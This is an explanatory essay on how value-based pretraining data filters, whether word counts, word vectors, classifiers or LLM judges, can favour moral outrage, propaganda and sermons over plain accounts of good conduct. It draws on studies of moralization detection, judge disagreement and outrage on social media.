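# Why data filters that look for good values can favor moral outrage, propaganda and preaching

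## What a value filter does and why moral language could mislead it

A value filter selects text for training a language model. It scores documents for the values they express, such as honesty, care or fairness, and keeps or repeats the high-scoring ones. Researchers have proposed such filters in the hope that a model trained on better examples will behave better. But a document can be full of words about right and wrong without showing any good conduct or judgment. Angry posts, partisan attacks, extremist manifestos and sermons all use many such words, so a filter that responds to the words could rank these texts above a plain story about somebody doing the right thing.

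Developers apply the filter before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large corpus, much of it web pages. Developers train it to act as an assistant later. Pretraining corpora are far too big for people to read, so developers automate the choice of which documents to keep. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used about 500 million documents, which were only a sample of a larger collection.

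### From a rubric to a training set

*propella-1* (2026) traces the dominant filtering method since 2024 to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. A large model scores a sample of documents, and a small classifier learns to imitate those scores. The classifier then scores the whole corpus, and developers keep the documents above a cutoff. The same method produces a value filter if the large model is asked "how well does this page express good values?" instead of "how educational is this page?"

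Filtering starts with a rubric, the written instructions and scale for scoring a document. The rubric in *TBDFiltering* (2026) assigns the scoring model the role of a "meticulous AI Data Curator" and gives equal weight to linguistic quality and knowledge value. A rubric for values would replace these criteria with virtues or principles.

Next, a language model prompted with the rubric (an LLM judge) scores a sample. For LilMoo, a small Hindi model, the judge Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rated 320,000 documents on separate five-level scales for educational usefulness and toxicity, according to *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026). Running so large a model on the full corpus would have cost too much, so the developers trained smaller classifiers on the judge's ratings. This matters for values because a small classifier is trained without the rubric. It learns whatever features of the text best predict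 the judge's scores, and vocabulary is among the easiest to learn.

The classifier then scores every document. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), scoring 322 million rows of web text took about 72 hours on 32 graphics processors. The scorer split each document into chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and averaged the chunks' scores. If a value filter did the same, a novel with one scene about an act of honesty could score lower than a two-paragraph denunciation, because nearly all of the novel's several hundred chunks would be about something else, while the denunciation would fit in a single chunk.

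The last step is deciding what to keep. *Edu-QuRating* kept only documents that cleared the median on each of three separate scores. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a composite score to remove 25.8% of web samples and sort the rest into buckets for sampling, so that higher-scoring samples can appear more often in training. Developers can also adjust how much text they draw from each source instead of selecting individual documents, which *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a separate family of methods.

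Developers already use this method to find harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), GPT-4 and a Llama model scored web pages for safety risk, and lightweight classifiers learned from scores like these. Minder and colleagues used a safety classifier to score all their documents from 0 to 5, and treated scores of 3 or higher as harmful. Those documents made up 5.5% of the text. A value filter may need to find something much rarer. If only a few documents in a thousand show real moral judgment, even a fairly accurate classifier could flag more lookalikes than real cases, and text that merely sounds moral could fill the top of its ranking.

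### Proposals to select for good values

Selecting text for its good values is a newer idea than removing harmful text, and the main proposals are still largely untested. Clarke (2024), in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, sketched an approach between the two. An LLM would rate each document from 0 to 100 for an undesirable trait that the developer picks, such as deception. The developer would then drop documents that score above one threshold and have a model rewrite those that score between it and a lower one. Clarke estimated that this would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3, but did not train a model to test the idea.

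Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, go further in *Positive Alignment*. They want developers to move from removing bad data to deliberately adding good data. They would select "high-quality prosocial discourse", repeat ethical writing from many cultures, and replace toxicity classifiers with "flourishing-aware filters" that can tell mere politeness from "genuine moral depth". That last requirement brings them close to conceding the main difficulty, which is that moral language could mislead a filter. They propose the filter as a research goal and have not built one. They also warn that training for values could degenerate into "manipulation, flattery, or homogenized moralizing".

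Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, give a more exact recipe. They describe values with the scheme of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted human values into ten kinds, among them benevolence, tradition, power and security. A value profile is then a list of ten numbers. Given a target profile *v*<sub>target</sub>, the developer computes a profile *v*(*d*) for each candidate document *d* and keeps the document if

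‖*v*(*d*) − *v*<sub>target</sub>‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is a radius that the developer sets. Documents that reinforce the unwanted orientation go into the mix less often.

The problem lies in *v*(*d*), because Zhang and colleagues define their mapping for answers to survey questions, not for web pages. A model picks a point on a response scale for each of 242 items from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and each item counts for or against one or more of the ten values. To score web pages, somebody would have to build a separate scorer for running text, which could be anything from a word count to an LLM judge.

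They also do not report having run this step, which they reserve for values that prompting, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning all fail to shift. Across two models and ten values, that happened once, for Tradition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They count the case as a successful prediction, but their test on fresh data confirmed only that the other methods failed again, not that a curated corpus would succeed. The case is also awkward because Tradition in Schwartz's scheme covers respect for custom and religion, so scripture and sermons would be obvious candidates for the corpus.

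The motive for filtering by values is reasonable, since pretraining text does seem to shape what a model later prefers. Minder and colleagues improved a model's choices in moral dilemmas by inserting short value reflections into about a tenth of the training documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports gains from adding synthetic positive text about AI, and only marginal further improvement from filtering. But language models wrote the good text in both projects, so neither tested whether developers can find such text among existing web pages by scoring them for values.

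### Four things a rubric may reward

"Expresses good values" is an ambiguous instruction. A text can mention a value, as a news report does when it notes that councillors argued about fairness in rents. It can assert one ("cruelty to animals is wrong"). It can demand that other people live up to one. Or it can depict somebody who acts on a value, with or without naming it. Three invented passages show how far apart these can be. An outraged post:

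> They stole from the sick and they feel no shame. Corrupt, cruel, disgusting people. If you stay silent you are guilty too. Share this.

A sermon:

> Children, be honest and be merciful, for the Lord is just. Greed is a sin against your neighbor. Repent of it, and keep your duty to the poor.

And a plain account:

> My brother found $640 in an envelope on the 14 bus. There was a bakery's deposit slip in it, so he got off, walked back six blocks and gave it to the woman at the counter, which made him miss his shift.

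A quarter of the words in the post are moral language, meaning words that express or invoke right and wrong: *stole*, *shame*, *corrupt*, *cruel*, *disgusting*, *guilty*. This share, called moral density, is also a quarter for the sermon. It is zero for the story about the envelope, although that is the only one of the three texts in which anybody does anything honest. The post asserts without evidence that certain people are wicked and demands that the reader join in, while the sermon demands decent conduct from its listeners.

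A capable LLM judge could recognize the brother as honest, but whether judges do so reliably, and whether small classifiers learn it from them, needs testing. The way researchers already label values in text gives some reason for concern, because their labels often record only that a value is mentioned. The annotation guide in *Social Story Frames* (2025) has annotators pick a value by thematic relevance, "even if the text is not fully endorsing the value". A worked example in a prompt from *MoVa* (2025) is a post that plays down the death of Sandra Bland, a Black woman who died in a Texas jail in 2015, by saying that people die unjustly every day. The sample answer marks both care and fairness as present because the post mentions people dying and whether their deaths are justified.

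The news articles and political manifestos used in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) came with labels that separate a value attained from a value constrained. The researchers merged the two labels because they only wanted to know whether the value was present. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) criticizes earlier work for neglecting such distinctions, and adds a second model to detect whether a comment is for or against the value. Counting mentions of a value is a sensible way to find out what a text is about, but it is a mistake for a developer to use the count to decide what a model should imitate.

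A value filter needs a separate test for demands. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) defines moralization as having a moral value, an explicit or implicit demand, and an argument that links them. The invented post and sermon both meet this definition, and the account does not. Harm filters also have to distinguish mention from endorsement. The classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts pages in each category of harm into safe, topical and toxic, so that a page about hate speech need not count as hate speech. Even with the topical class, most of its false alarms were pages that reported on harm.

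It may be wrong for a filter to always prefer depiction. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on text about animals to measure the effect of ten linguistic features. They found that explicit moral vocabulary and assertive certainty both moved the model toward pro-animal-welfare reasoning. Moral words may therefore be a good way to make a model adopt a stance, but that stance could be a bad one, since extremists also assert things with great certainty.

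### The genres at issue

Researchers who study moral language often use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concern into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *MFTCXplain* (2025) maps these onto five domains of moral language, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) traces the best-known instruments for measuring them, including a dictionary of moral words, to work by Graham and colleagues in 2009. A filter that counted all five would reward obedience, loyalty to the group and disgust at the impure, which propagandists appeal to as readily as parents do.

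Moral outrage is anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation, usually with blame for whoever committed it. Partisan polemic argues for one political side by attacking another. Propaganda is messaging that a government, party or movement uses to influence what the public believes or does, and it can be true or false. A manifesto is a public declaration of aims and grievances, and the term is used for both election platforms and the documents some terrorists leave behind. A sermon is a talk in which a religious teacher interprets a text or doctrine and urges listeners to live by it.

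Moral outrage, propaganda and preaching are not bad by definition. Abolitionists were outraged, wrote polemics and preached sermons, and they were right about slavery. A model trained without such writing would handle politics and religion poorly. A filter would cause problems if it selected these genres for their vocabulary and left too little text that shows how people behave well when nobody is talking about morality.

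### The argument as a chain

The argument that a careless value filter does harm depends on four claims. First, texts with more moral words tend to score higher. Second, some genres use moral words much more densely than others. Third, a score threshold turns a moderate difference in average score between genres into a large difference in how much of each genre passes. Fourth, a model trained on the texts that pass picks up their tone or stance. The harm occurs only if all four are true, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The second is easy to check by counting words from a list of moral terms in each genre. The first depends on the particular rubric, judge and classifier, so a finding about one filter may not apply to another.

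The direct test would be to run a value filter over a corpus whose genres are known and compare each genre's share before and after filtering. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest audits study other filters or group text by something other than genre. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares filters meant to reduce harm and reports that quality filters leave most toxic content in place. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines how 16 pretraining filters treat African American Language, a dialect that can occur in any genre.

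There is some evidence that style can change a filter's decision. According to *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found in 2026 that rephrasing documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision for about 7% of them. That share is modest, and encyclopedic writing is very different from preaching, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with a value filter and moral words.

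## How moral words become a high score

Whether moral words raise a document's score depends on how the scorer works. A developer can count words from a list of moral words, use word vectors to compare a document with such a list, train a classifier on texts that people have labeled, or prompt an LLM judge with a rubric. A word count will always reward moral words because it measures nothing else. An LLM judge might also reward them, but this has to be tested, and the evidence so far is indirect.

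### Counting words

The usual list is the Moral Foundations Dictionary. According to *Morality-based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* (2021), its original version has 156 whole words and 168 word stems, covering the virtues and vices of the five moral foundations and some general moral terms. A stem matches every word that begins with it, so "venerat" catches both "venerated" and "veneration".

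Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, set out how the count works. A program splits the document into tokens and looks up each token, or its base form, in the dictionary. Every match adds one to the tally of the foundation that the word belongs to. A few words belong to two foundations, such as "exploit", which counts for both care and purity. The score of a document *d* for a foundation *f* is

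*s*<sub>*f*</sub>(*d*) = *n*<sub>*f*</sub>(*d*) / *N*(*d*),

where *n*<sub>*f*</sub>(*d*) is the number of matches and *N*(*d*) is the number of tokens in the document. A loyalty score of 0.05 means that one token in twenty is a loyalty word. Counting every matching word once, whatever its foundation, gives the document's moral density. Virtues and vices go into the same tally here, so "compassion" and "cruel" both raise the score for care.

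Longer texts tend to score higher unless the count of dictionary words is divided by length. In 6,800 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, Nguyen and colleagues found that longer posts contained more dictionary words, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.98 depending on the dictionary. The strong relationship disappeared once they divided by length. But dividing by length, like averaging over chunks, favors short texts that contain little besides moral judgment.

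Researchers have since built larger lists, which overlap little. The original has 591 words with its stems written out, and its successor has about 2,100, but the two share only 281. A third version, the extended dictionary, has 3,270 words, nearly 90% of which appear in neither of the others. Its makers asked annotators to highlight the parts of news articles that expressed a given foundation, and weighted each word by how often it was highlighted. "Suffer", for example, has a weight of 0.32 for care. This method also picks up words that merely happened to be in highlighted passages, and the top words for purity include "swamp", "rigged" and "wing". The extended dictionary's score is an average over the matching words only, so a page with one heavily weighted word can outscore a page with fifty lighter ones. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) lists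 other dictionaries derived from the original, including MoralStrength, which grades about 1,000 words by how strongly they relate to a foundation.

No version of the count records who did what to whom. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 140-word post by somebody who has given up on a sister addicted to meth. The post contains only one word from the moral dictionary, "refuses" (the sister refuses help), so it is counted as being about authority. The successor dictionary lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so posts about fathers and posts about mothers get different moral profiles whatever happens in them.

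A moral word also counts the same whatever the speaker means by it. Kraft and Klemmensen, in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, found that liberal and conservative politicians use the same moral terms but attach different meanings to them. Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Moral reckoning*, compared several dictionary measures with trained coders' judgments of German political manifestos, and none of the measures captured the trends that the coders saw. Researchers still use these measures widely, on material as different as Nazi propaganda and sermons, because they are inexpensive and anybody can check which words produced a score.

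### Four passages scored by hand

Four invented passages of exactly 40 words each show how badly a count can go wrong. One is an account of a neighbor:

> After her neighbor broke a hip in January, she carried in coal, lit the stove, emptied the bucket and made porridge for two every morning before work. She did this until April and told people she liked the company at breakfast.

Another is a notice in a hospital:

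> Please don't abuse the night staff. They can't change the waiting time, and a cruel remark stays with a tired nurse for days. If you want to protest, write to the manager. Her address is on the door by reception.

Then there is a news report about a hearing:

> The committee heard two hours of evidence on the protest law. One witness discussed equity, another discussed honesty in public office, and a third compared how courts in four countries define violence. Members will vote on the draft in March.

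The last is a call to drive out some families:

> Decency and tradition command us. The families on Mill Street will not obey. They are the enemy: filthy, repulsive, a germ among the pious. Protect our peace. Be united, put their children out in the snow, and guard the gate.

Nguyen and colleagues print 75 sample words from the original dictionary, 15 for each foundation, which is enough for a count by hand. The call contains 13 of them: *decency*, *tradition*, *command*, *obey*, *enemy*, *filthy*, *repulsive*, *germ*, *pious*, *protect*, *peace*, *united* and *guard*. Its moral density is 13/40, or 32.5%. The hearing has four (*protest*, *equity*, *honesty*, *violence*), the notice has three (*abuse*, *cruel*, *protest*), and the story about the neighbor has none. A filter that ranked by moral density would put the call to throw children into the snow first and the story about the neighbor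 last.

Subtracting the number of vice words from the number of virtue words doesn't fix the problem. If words are classified by their ordinary sense, and "protest" counts as a vice word because the dictionary treats defiance of authority as a vice, the call has nine virtue words and four vice words, for a net score of +5. It still ranks first, because people who want to do something cruel usually describe their own side as decent and peaceful. The hospital notice drops to last place at −3, because it has to mention cruelty to ask people not to be cruel.

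Suppose the rubric instead asks what would happen to other people if readers copied the behavior the passage shows or urges. The scale runs from −2 for serious harm to +2 for substantial help, with 0 for no effect.

| Passage | Moral words | Moral density | Virtue words minus vice words | Conduct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to drive out families | 13 | 32.5% | +5 | −2 |
| News report on a hearing | 4 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
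| Hospital notice | 3 | 7.5% | −3 | +1 |
| Account of a neighbor | 0 | 0% | 0 | +2 |

The conduct scores rank the passages in the exact reverse of the word-count order, because the passages were written to make the two measures disagree. They prove that a word count can fail this badly, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would fail on real web pages. Many kind people there use moral words, and many pages without moral words are about topics unrelated to conduct, such as printer cartridges.

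### Comparing word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word, so that words which occur in similar contexts get similar lists. With word vectors, a document can score for moral content even if none of its words are in the dictionary. The version that Nguyen and colleagues describe starts from a short list of seed words for each foundation. For care these are *kindness*, *compassion*, *nurture*, *empathy*, *suffer*, *cruel*, *hurt* and *harm*. The program averages the vectors *w*<sub>*i*</sub> of the *n*<sub>*f*</sub> seed words and, separately, of the *n*<sub>*d*</sub> words in the document:

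*c*<sub>*f*</sub> = (1/*n*<sub>*f*</sub>) Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>  and  *c*<sub>*d*</sub> = (1/*n*<sub>*d*</sub>) Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two averages,

*s*(*d*, *f*) = (*c*<sub>*d*</sub> · *c*<sub>*f*</sub>) / (‖*c*<sub>*d*</sub>‖ ‖*c*<sub>*f*</sub>‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

A crude model shows how this relates to moral density. Suppose that every moral word had the vector (1, 0) and every other word had (0, 1). A document with a share *p* of moral words would then have the average (*p*, 1 − *p*), and its similarity to the moral list would be

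*p* / √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

This rises with *p*. The call to drive out the families would score 0.43, the hearing 0.11, the notice 0.08 and the neighbor 0, the same wrong order as before. Real vectors are less tidy. Nguyen and colleagues used vectors of 200 numbers each, learned from 27 billion tokens of tweets, and among these "hip" or "porridge" might lie a little closer to "nurture" than "committee" does. The neighbor could then score above 0, but the method would still give the highest score to a text that uses moral terms throughout.

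Averaging also ignores word order. "The soldiers protected the children from the mob" and "the mob protected the soldiers from the children" contain the same words, so they get the same score. Because the care list includes words for both kindness and cruelty, a high care score means only that a text is about helping or hurting.

Some researchers deal with that last problem by subtracting the average vector of the vice words from the average vector of the virtue words. This gives an axis from vice to virtue, on which each word has a positive or negative position. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this approach to measure how strongly models' explanations of their answers draw on each foundation. But the final formula squares each word's distance from a baseline, which removes the sign, so strong vice counts as much as strong virtue. That is reasonable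 for measuring moral intensity, but a developer who used the formula to find good examples would also be selecting for intensity.

Word-vector scores have been used to select text on a small scale. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) wanted Reddit comments with moral content for people to label, but random sampling found too few. They scored every comment by its similarity to moral seed words, then drew half of their sample from comments above the 95th percentile and half from lower-scoring ones. The majority of annotators still found no moral concern in 10,220 of the 16,123 comments. This is not an error rate, because the sample included lower-scoring comments by design, but the gain in moral content was clearly modest.

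### Training a classifier on labels

A classifier trained on labeled examples estimates the probability that a label applies to a text. Unlike a word count, it can use context. Nguyen and colleagues trained one, called Mformer, on 87,135 labeled tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. It outperformed word counts and word vectors on every dataset they tried, and it gave similar scores to posts about mothers and posts about fathers.

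Such a classifier learns to detect whatever its labels mark. Annotators for these datasets marked whether a moral concern was present. Nguyen and colleagues merged the labels for virtue and vice, and counted a text as positive if even one annotator had marked it. A text about child abuse and a text about nursing a child are therefore both correct examples of care, and a perfect classifier would give both a high score. They built Mformer to study moral language, and these labels are fine for that purpose. If a developer used it as a value filter, the errors would come from using it for a different purpose rather than from inaccurate classification.

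Classifiers also become less accurate on kinds of text they weren't trained on. A common measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, with recall, the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. In experiments by Trager and colleagues, a classifier trained and tested on tweets had an F1 of 0.75 for care and 0.82 for fairness. When the same kind of classifier was trained on tweets but tested on Reddit comments, the scores were 0.43 and 0.34. Part of the drop for fairness comes from a change in the labels, because the Reddit annotators split fairness into equality and proportionality, but care kept its definition and still lost more than 40% of its score. A pretraining corpus contains far more kinds of text than Twitter and Reddit, so a classifier trained on a few of them could easily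 rely on familiar moral words to label the rest.

### Judging with an LLM

An LLM judge reads the whole text along with the rubric, so its score or label can reflect word order, context and irony. Given the conduct rubric above, a good judge would easily rank the neighbor above the call to drive out the families. But a filter also has to handle less obvious cases, where moral vocabulary might still sway the judge. The most detailed evidence on whether it does comes from *The Moralization Corpus*, by Maria Becker and colleagues at Heidelberg University.

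Becker's team compiled a dictionary of about 3,000 words that may indicate moral talk, and collected five-sentence passages containing at least one of them. In effect, every passage had passed a simple filter for moral words. The German part of the collection has 11,503 passages from seven genres. Annotators then marked which passages moralized, meaning that they used a moral value to back a demand.

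Only 21.2% of the passages moralized. The share was 36.1% in parliamentary debates, 33.6% in opinion pieces, 32.5% in interviews and 27.8% in letters to the editor, but 12.1% in court reports, 7.3% in discussions among Wikipedia editors and 5.5% in non-fiction books. The overall figure is probably too low, because experts later rechecked the neutral passages in the test portion and found many moralizations that the annotators had missed. Even after that recheck, neutral passages in the test portion outnumbered moralizing ones by 55% to 45%. So a filter that kept any text with a moral word would mostly collect neutral uses of such words, in court cases and history for example. It would also raise the share of political argument, but moral words alone are a poor guide even to preaching.

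The team then tested five LLMs: Llama 4 Scout, Cohere's Command A, Mistral Small 3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model judged each test passage under seven prompts, which ranged from a minimal instruction to a version of the annotators' manual. Three experts and two student assistants with a few months' experience also judged 150 of the passages with the same detailed instructions. The LLMs labeled 59% of these passages as moralizations, while the experts averaged 38% and the students labeled 23% and 24%.

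The corpus's reference labels, which came from several rounds of review, count 73 of the 150 passages as moralizations, or 49%. The models' share was ten points higher and the experts' about ten points lower, so the models did not exaggerate by half, as a comparison with the experts alone would suggest. The experts and students also differed from each other more than the models differed from the reference labels. People disagree a lot about what counts as moralizing, and the team considered the passage borderline in ten of the 12 cases where models and humans diverged most sharply.

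The team compared the models' labels for the 150 passages with the majority judgment of the five people, and analyzed 729 false positives and 85 false negatives. In many of the false positives, a model called a passage moralizing because it contained words such as "duty", "responsibility", "right" or "wrong", even though they were used neutrally, as in a description or a quotation. One such passage, from a history book about the two world wars, mentions reckless politicians, massacres and the plague but contains no demands on the reader. Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest models in the test, made this mistake most. The stronger models' false positives were more often borderline cases.

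Passages judged to moralize also tended to have a higher density of moral words. At least five moral words or phrases appeared in 28 of the 31 passages that models and humans agreed were moralizing, and in nine of the 36 they agreed were not. Becker's team takes this as a sign that moral vocabulary serves as a cue. But the comparison covers only cases where humans and models agreed, so the density of moral words here is a fairly good clue to the right answer. To measure how much moral words influence the models' verdicts, researchers would have to add or remove them while keeping the demand the same.

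Better instructions helped considerably. Command A's accuracy rose from 55% with the minimal prompt to 80% with the manual and a request for an explanation. Detailed prompts reduced false positives, which raised precision, but they also lowered recall because the models missed more real moralizations. Adding worked examples to the prompt had the opposite effect. A developer who asks a judge in one line whether a text expresses good values is using a similarly minimal prompt, which probably makes the judge most prone to false positives.

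The models were asked to detect moralization, not to rate how good the passages were, and Becker's team declined to say whether moralizing is good or bad. The study supports only the claim that moral words in a neutral text can make an LLM treat it as moral argument. It did not test whether this raises a score for good values. That depends on the rubric, since a judge could notice moralizing everywhere and still give it a low score. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would likely do better. But developers who have to score hundreds of thousands of documents often choose cheaper models, like the Qwen2.5 model that rated documents for LilMoo, so the weaknesses of small and mid-sized judges remain relevant.

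### When different kinds of good run together

"Good" can mean morally good, well written or valuable, and a filter may ask a judge about several of these at once. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep these meanings separate. They wrote 17 sentences about acts that ranged from very immoral to very moral, such as "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life", and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People who rated the 68 sentences kept morality and grammar separate, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two ratings.

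In many models, grammar ratings correlated with how moral the sentence was. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen2.5 7B gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77. It gave a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water 9.29. A second set of sentences described a moral or immoral act and also mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. Qwen2.5 7B's estimates of economic value correlated at 0.73 with how moral the act was, and far more weakly with what the object cost.

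Cho and colleagues also showed that the moral content was causing the errors. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to morality. When they reversed the activations along it while the model was rating grammar or price, the ratings became more accurate. Models that had only been pretrained showed the same internal overlap as the finished assistants, so later training is not needed to produce it. Cho and colleagues suspect that the many uses of "good" in pretraining text caused the overlap. Large closed models mostly did not show the effect for grammar, but some smaller closed models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, showed it for price.

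The result is partly reassuring for value filters. Moral content changed the ratings of grammar and price, but bad grammar and expensive objects barely changed the moral ratings, which had correlations of 0.91 or higher with people's ratings. The sentences mostly describe acts in plain words, like the story about the neighbor, so even a 7-billion-parameter model can recognize good conduct that nobody labels as good, at least in a single sentence with nothing else in it. A web page contains much more that could affect the rating.

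The worry applies more to filters meant to measure something other than values. If a judge gives a sentence a lower grammar score because it describes a crime, a quality filter may already be a weak value filter, even though nobody intended it to be. It would penalize well-written histories of atrocities, and it might also penalize some outraged posts, since they describe wrongdoing. The entanglement of quality scores with moral content therefore does not simply favor moral outrage. A developer who asks for one combined score for quality and values could also be counting moral content twice.

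### Different judges, different values

Judges also differ in how readily they find values in a text. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people in 14 countries to read summaries of novels and write the moral of each story. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled these morals with Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o found no value in 35.9% of the morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8%. A filter that kept every text with at least one value would keep 64% of these morals with GPT-4o as the judge and 95% with Gemini.

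The two models agreed on 85.3% of the individual yes-or-no labels and largely agreed on which values were common or rare. Wu and Piper suggest that the models may simply apply different thresholds, which developers could easily correct for if they checked. Another result is harder to correct for. Both models found values far more often in morals written by LLMs than in those written by people. GPT-4o found no values in only 2.6% of the LLM-written morals, and Gemini in only 0.1%. LLMs tend to state widely shared values outright, whereas a person may write that fate takes strange paths. A value filter could thus favor machine-written text over human text, for much the same reason that it could favor a sermon over a story.

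A judge can also mistake one value for another. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues had 20 models pick the main Schwartz value in 1,000 short Russian texts. The models chose the reference label 68.3% of the time and had it among their top three 89.2% of the time. Most mistakes were between related values, but the pattern varied by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the texts about universalism, which is concern for all people and nature, as benevolence, which is concern for those close to you. Other common errors were reading protection as a bid for power and tradition as conformity. A filter that aims at a target profile, like the one Zhang and colleagues propose, would repeat its judge's mistakes, so one aimed at concern for humanity could select texts about helping relatives instead.

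Chetvergov and colleagues asked which value a text expressed, not whether the conduct in it was acceptable, so these labels don't imply approval either. Of their 1,000 texts, 306 came from a collection of messages that other researchers had classed as inappropriate, and each still had a value to recognize.

Finally, a scorer may favor some moral words over others because of the model it started from. Reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score an assistant's answers, usually start as ordinary language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-token answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words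 about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favored words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

The same happened with words from the second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and purity higher. When asked about the worst thing, the pattern reversed for care, as one would expect, but stayed the same for authority, loyalty and purity. This suggests that these scores depended partly on the word itself, regardless of the question.

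To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues built their own reward models from both families with identical preference data and settings. The gap between agency and communion was still present at the start and narrowed during training. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a gap remained between Qwen-based models and the others. These tests used one-word answers, and nobody has shown that a reward model would have the same bias when ranking web pages. But if it did, two developers with the same rubric and training labels could end up with different corpora because they started from different base models. One corpus could have more talk of authority and fairness, and the other more talk of loyalty and purity.

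## Outrage and partisan attack on social media

Political posts on social media are likely to contain a lot of moral language. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, collected 26,000 tweets about five episodes in the United States, and annotators marked the ones that expressed moral outrage. The share ranged from 20% to 53%, depending on the episode. It is probably lower among political posts in general, because the team chose episodes that had caused public anger.

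Moral language in general has also become more common online. *Rising Moralization in Social Media Discourse* reports a sharp rise in its use across 9.7 million Twitter posts from 2013 to 2021 and a similar trend in 2.1 billion Reddit comments. The rise outpaced the change in two collections of traditional media. Individual users moralized more over time, and the mix of users also changed.

### Why people moralize in political posts

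Psychologists often say that moral and emotional content spreads because people share it to affirm their group identity, it stands out in a feed, and likes and ranking algorithms strengthen both tendencies. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025) summarizes this account. For example, if someone objecting to a cut in a clinic's budget writes "They are robbing sick children" instead of "The clinic will lose two nurses," the post shows more clearly which side the writer is on and is harder to scroll past.

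Audience size also seems to matter. PsyPost's *National political discourse uses more moralized and power-centric language* describes research that compared the tweets of US senators with those of city mayors, and Reddit comments about COVID-19 in national news forums with comments in city forums. The national discussions were more moralized. One possible reason is that people in the same city can argue about a particular clinic or road they all know, whereas a national audience shares few such details but does share words like "justice" and "freedom".

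*Morality in the anthropocene* adds the evolutionary explanation that compassion for victims and the urge to punish wrongdoers helped people live in small groups, and that algorithms and endless feeds now exploit both. This explanation is hard to test, but Brady and McLoughlin's team tested the narrower claim that likes and shares encourage people to express outrage.

### How likes and shares teach outrage

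The team trained a classifier on its labeled tweets and ran it on 12.7 million tweets from the histories of 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, who were less politically engaged on average, had tweeted about a passenger forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines plane. The researchers checked whether people expressed more outrage after a day on which their outraged tweets had received more feedback. They adjusted for how often each person tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week, and how much feedback their other tweets received.

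Doubling the likes and shares for outrage on one day was associated with 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day the person tweeted. Brady and colleagues point out that such small effects can add up over time and across a network, and that popular accounts may see much larger jumps in feedback. But the effect can't simply be compounded daily, because it was weaker for people who had been tweeting longer. It was also weaker for people in ideologically extreme networks, who expressed more outrage to begin with.

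People choose whom to follow, so tweet histories alone can't show whether an extreme network makes its members angrier or attracts people who are already angry. The researchers therefore ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, each with 120 participants. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. For one group, three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the other, all were neutral. Then, in each of 30 rounds, participants chose one of two political tweets to post and saw how many likes it received. Their goal was to collect as many likes as possible.

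On the first choice, before any feedback, participants who had seen the outraged feed strongly favored the outraged tweet. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often as the rounds went on. In the second, participants who had seen the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead. So people can learn either outrage or restraint from feedback. But on real platforms, if the engagement studies are right, outrage tends to receive more of the feedback.

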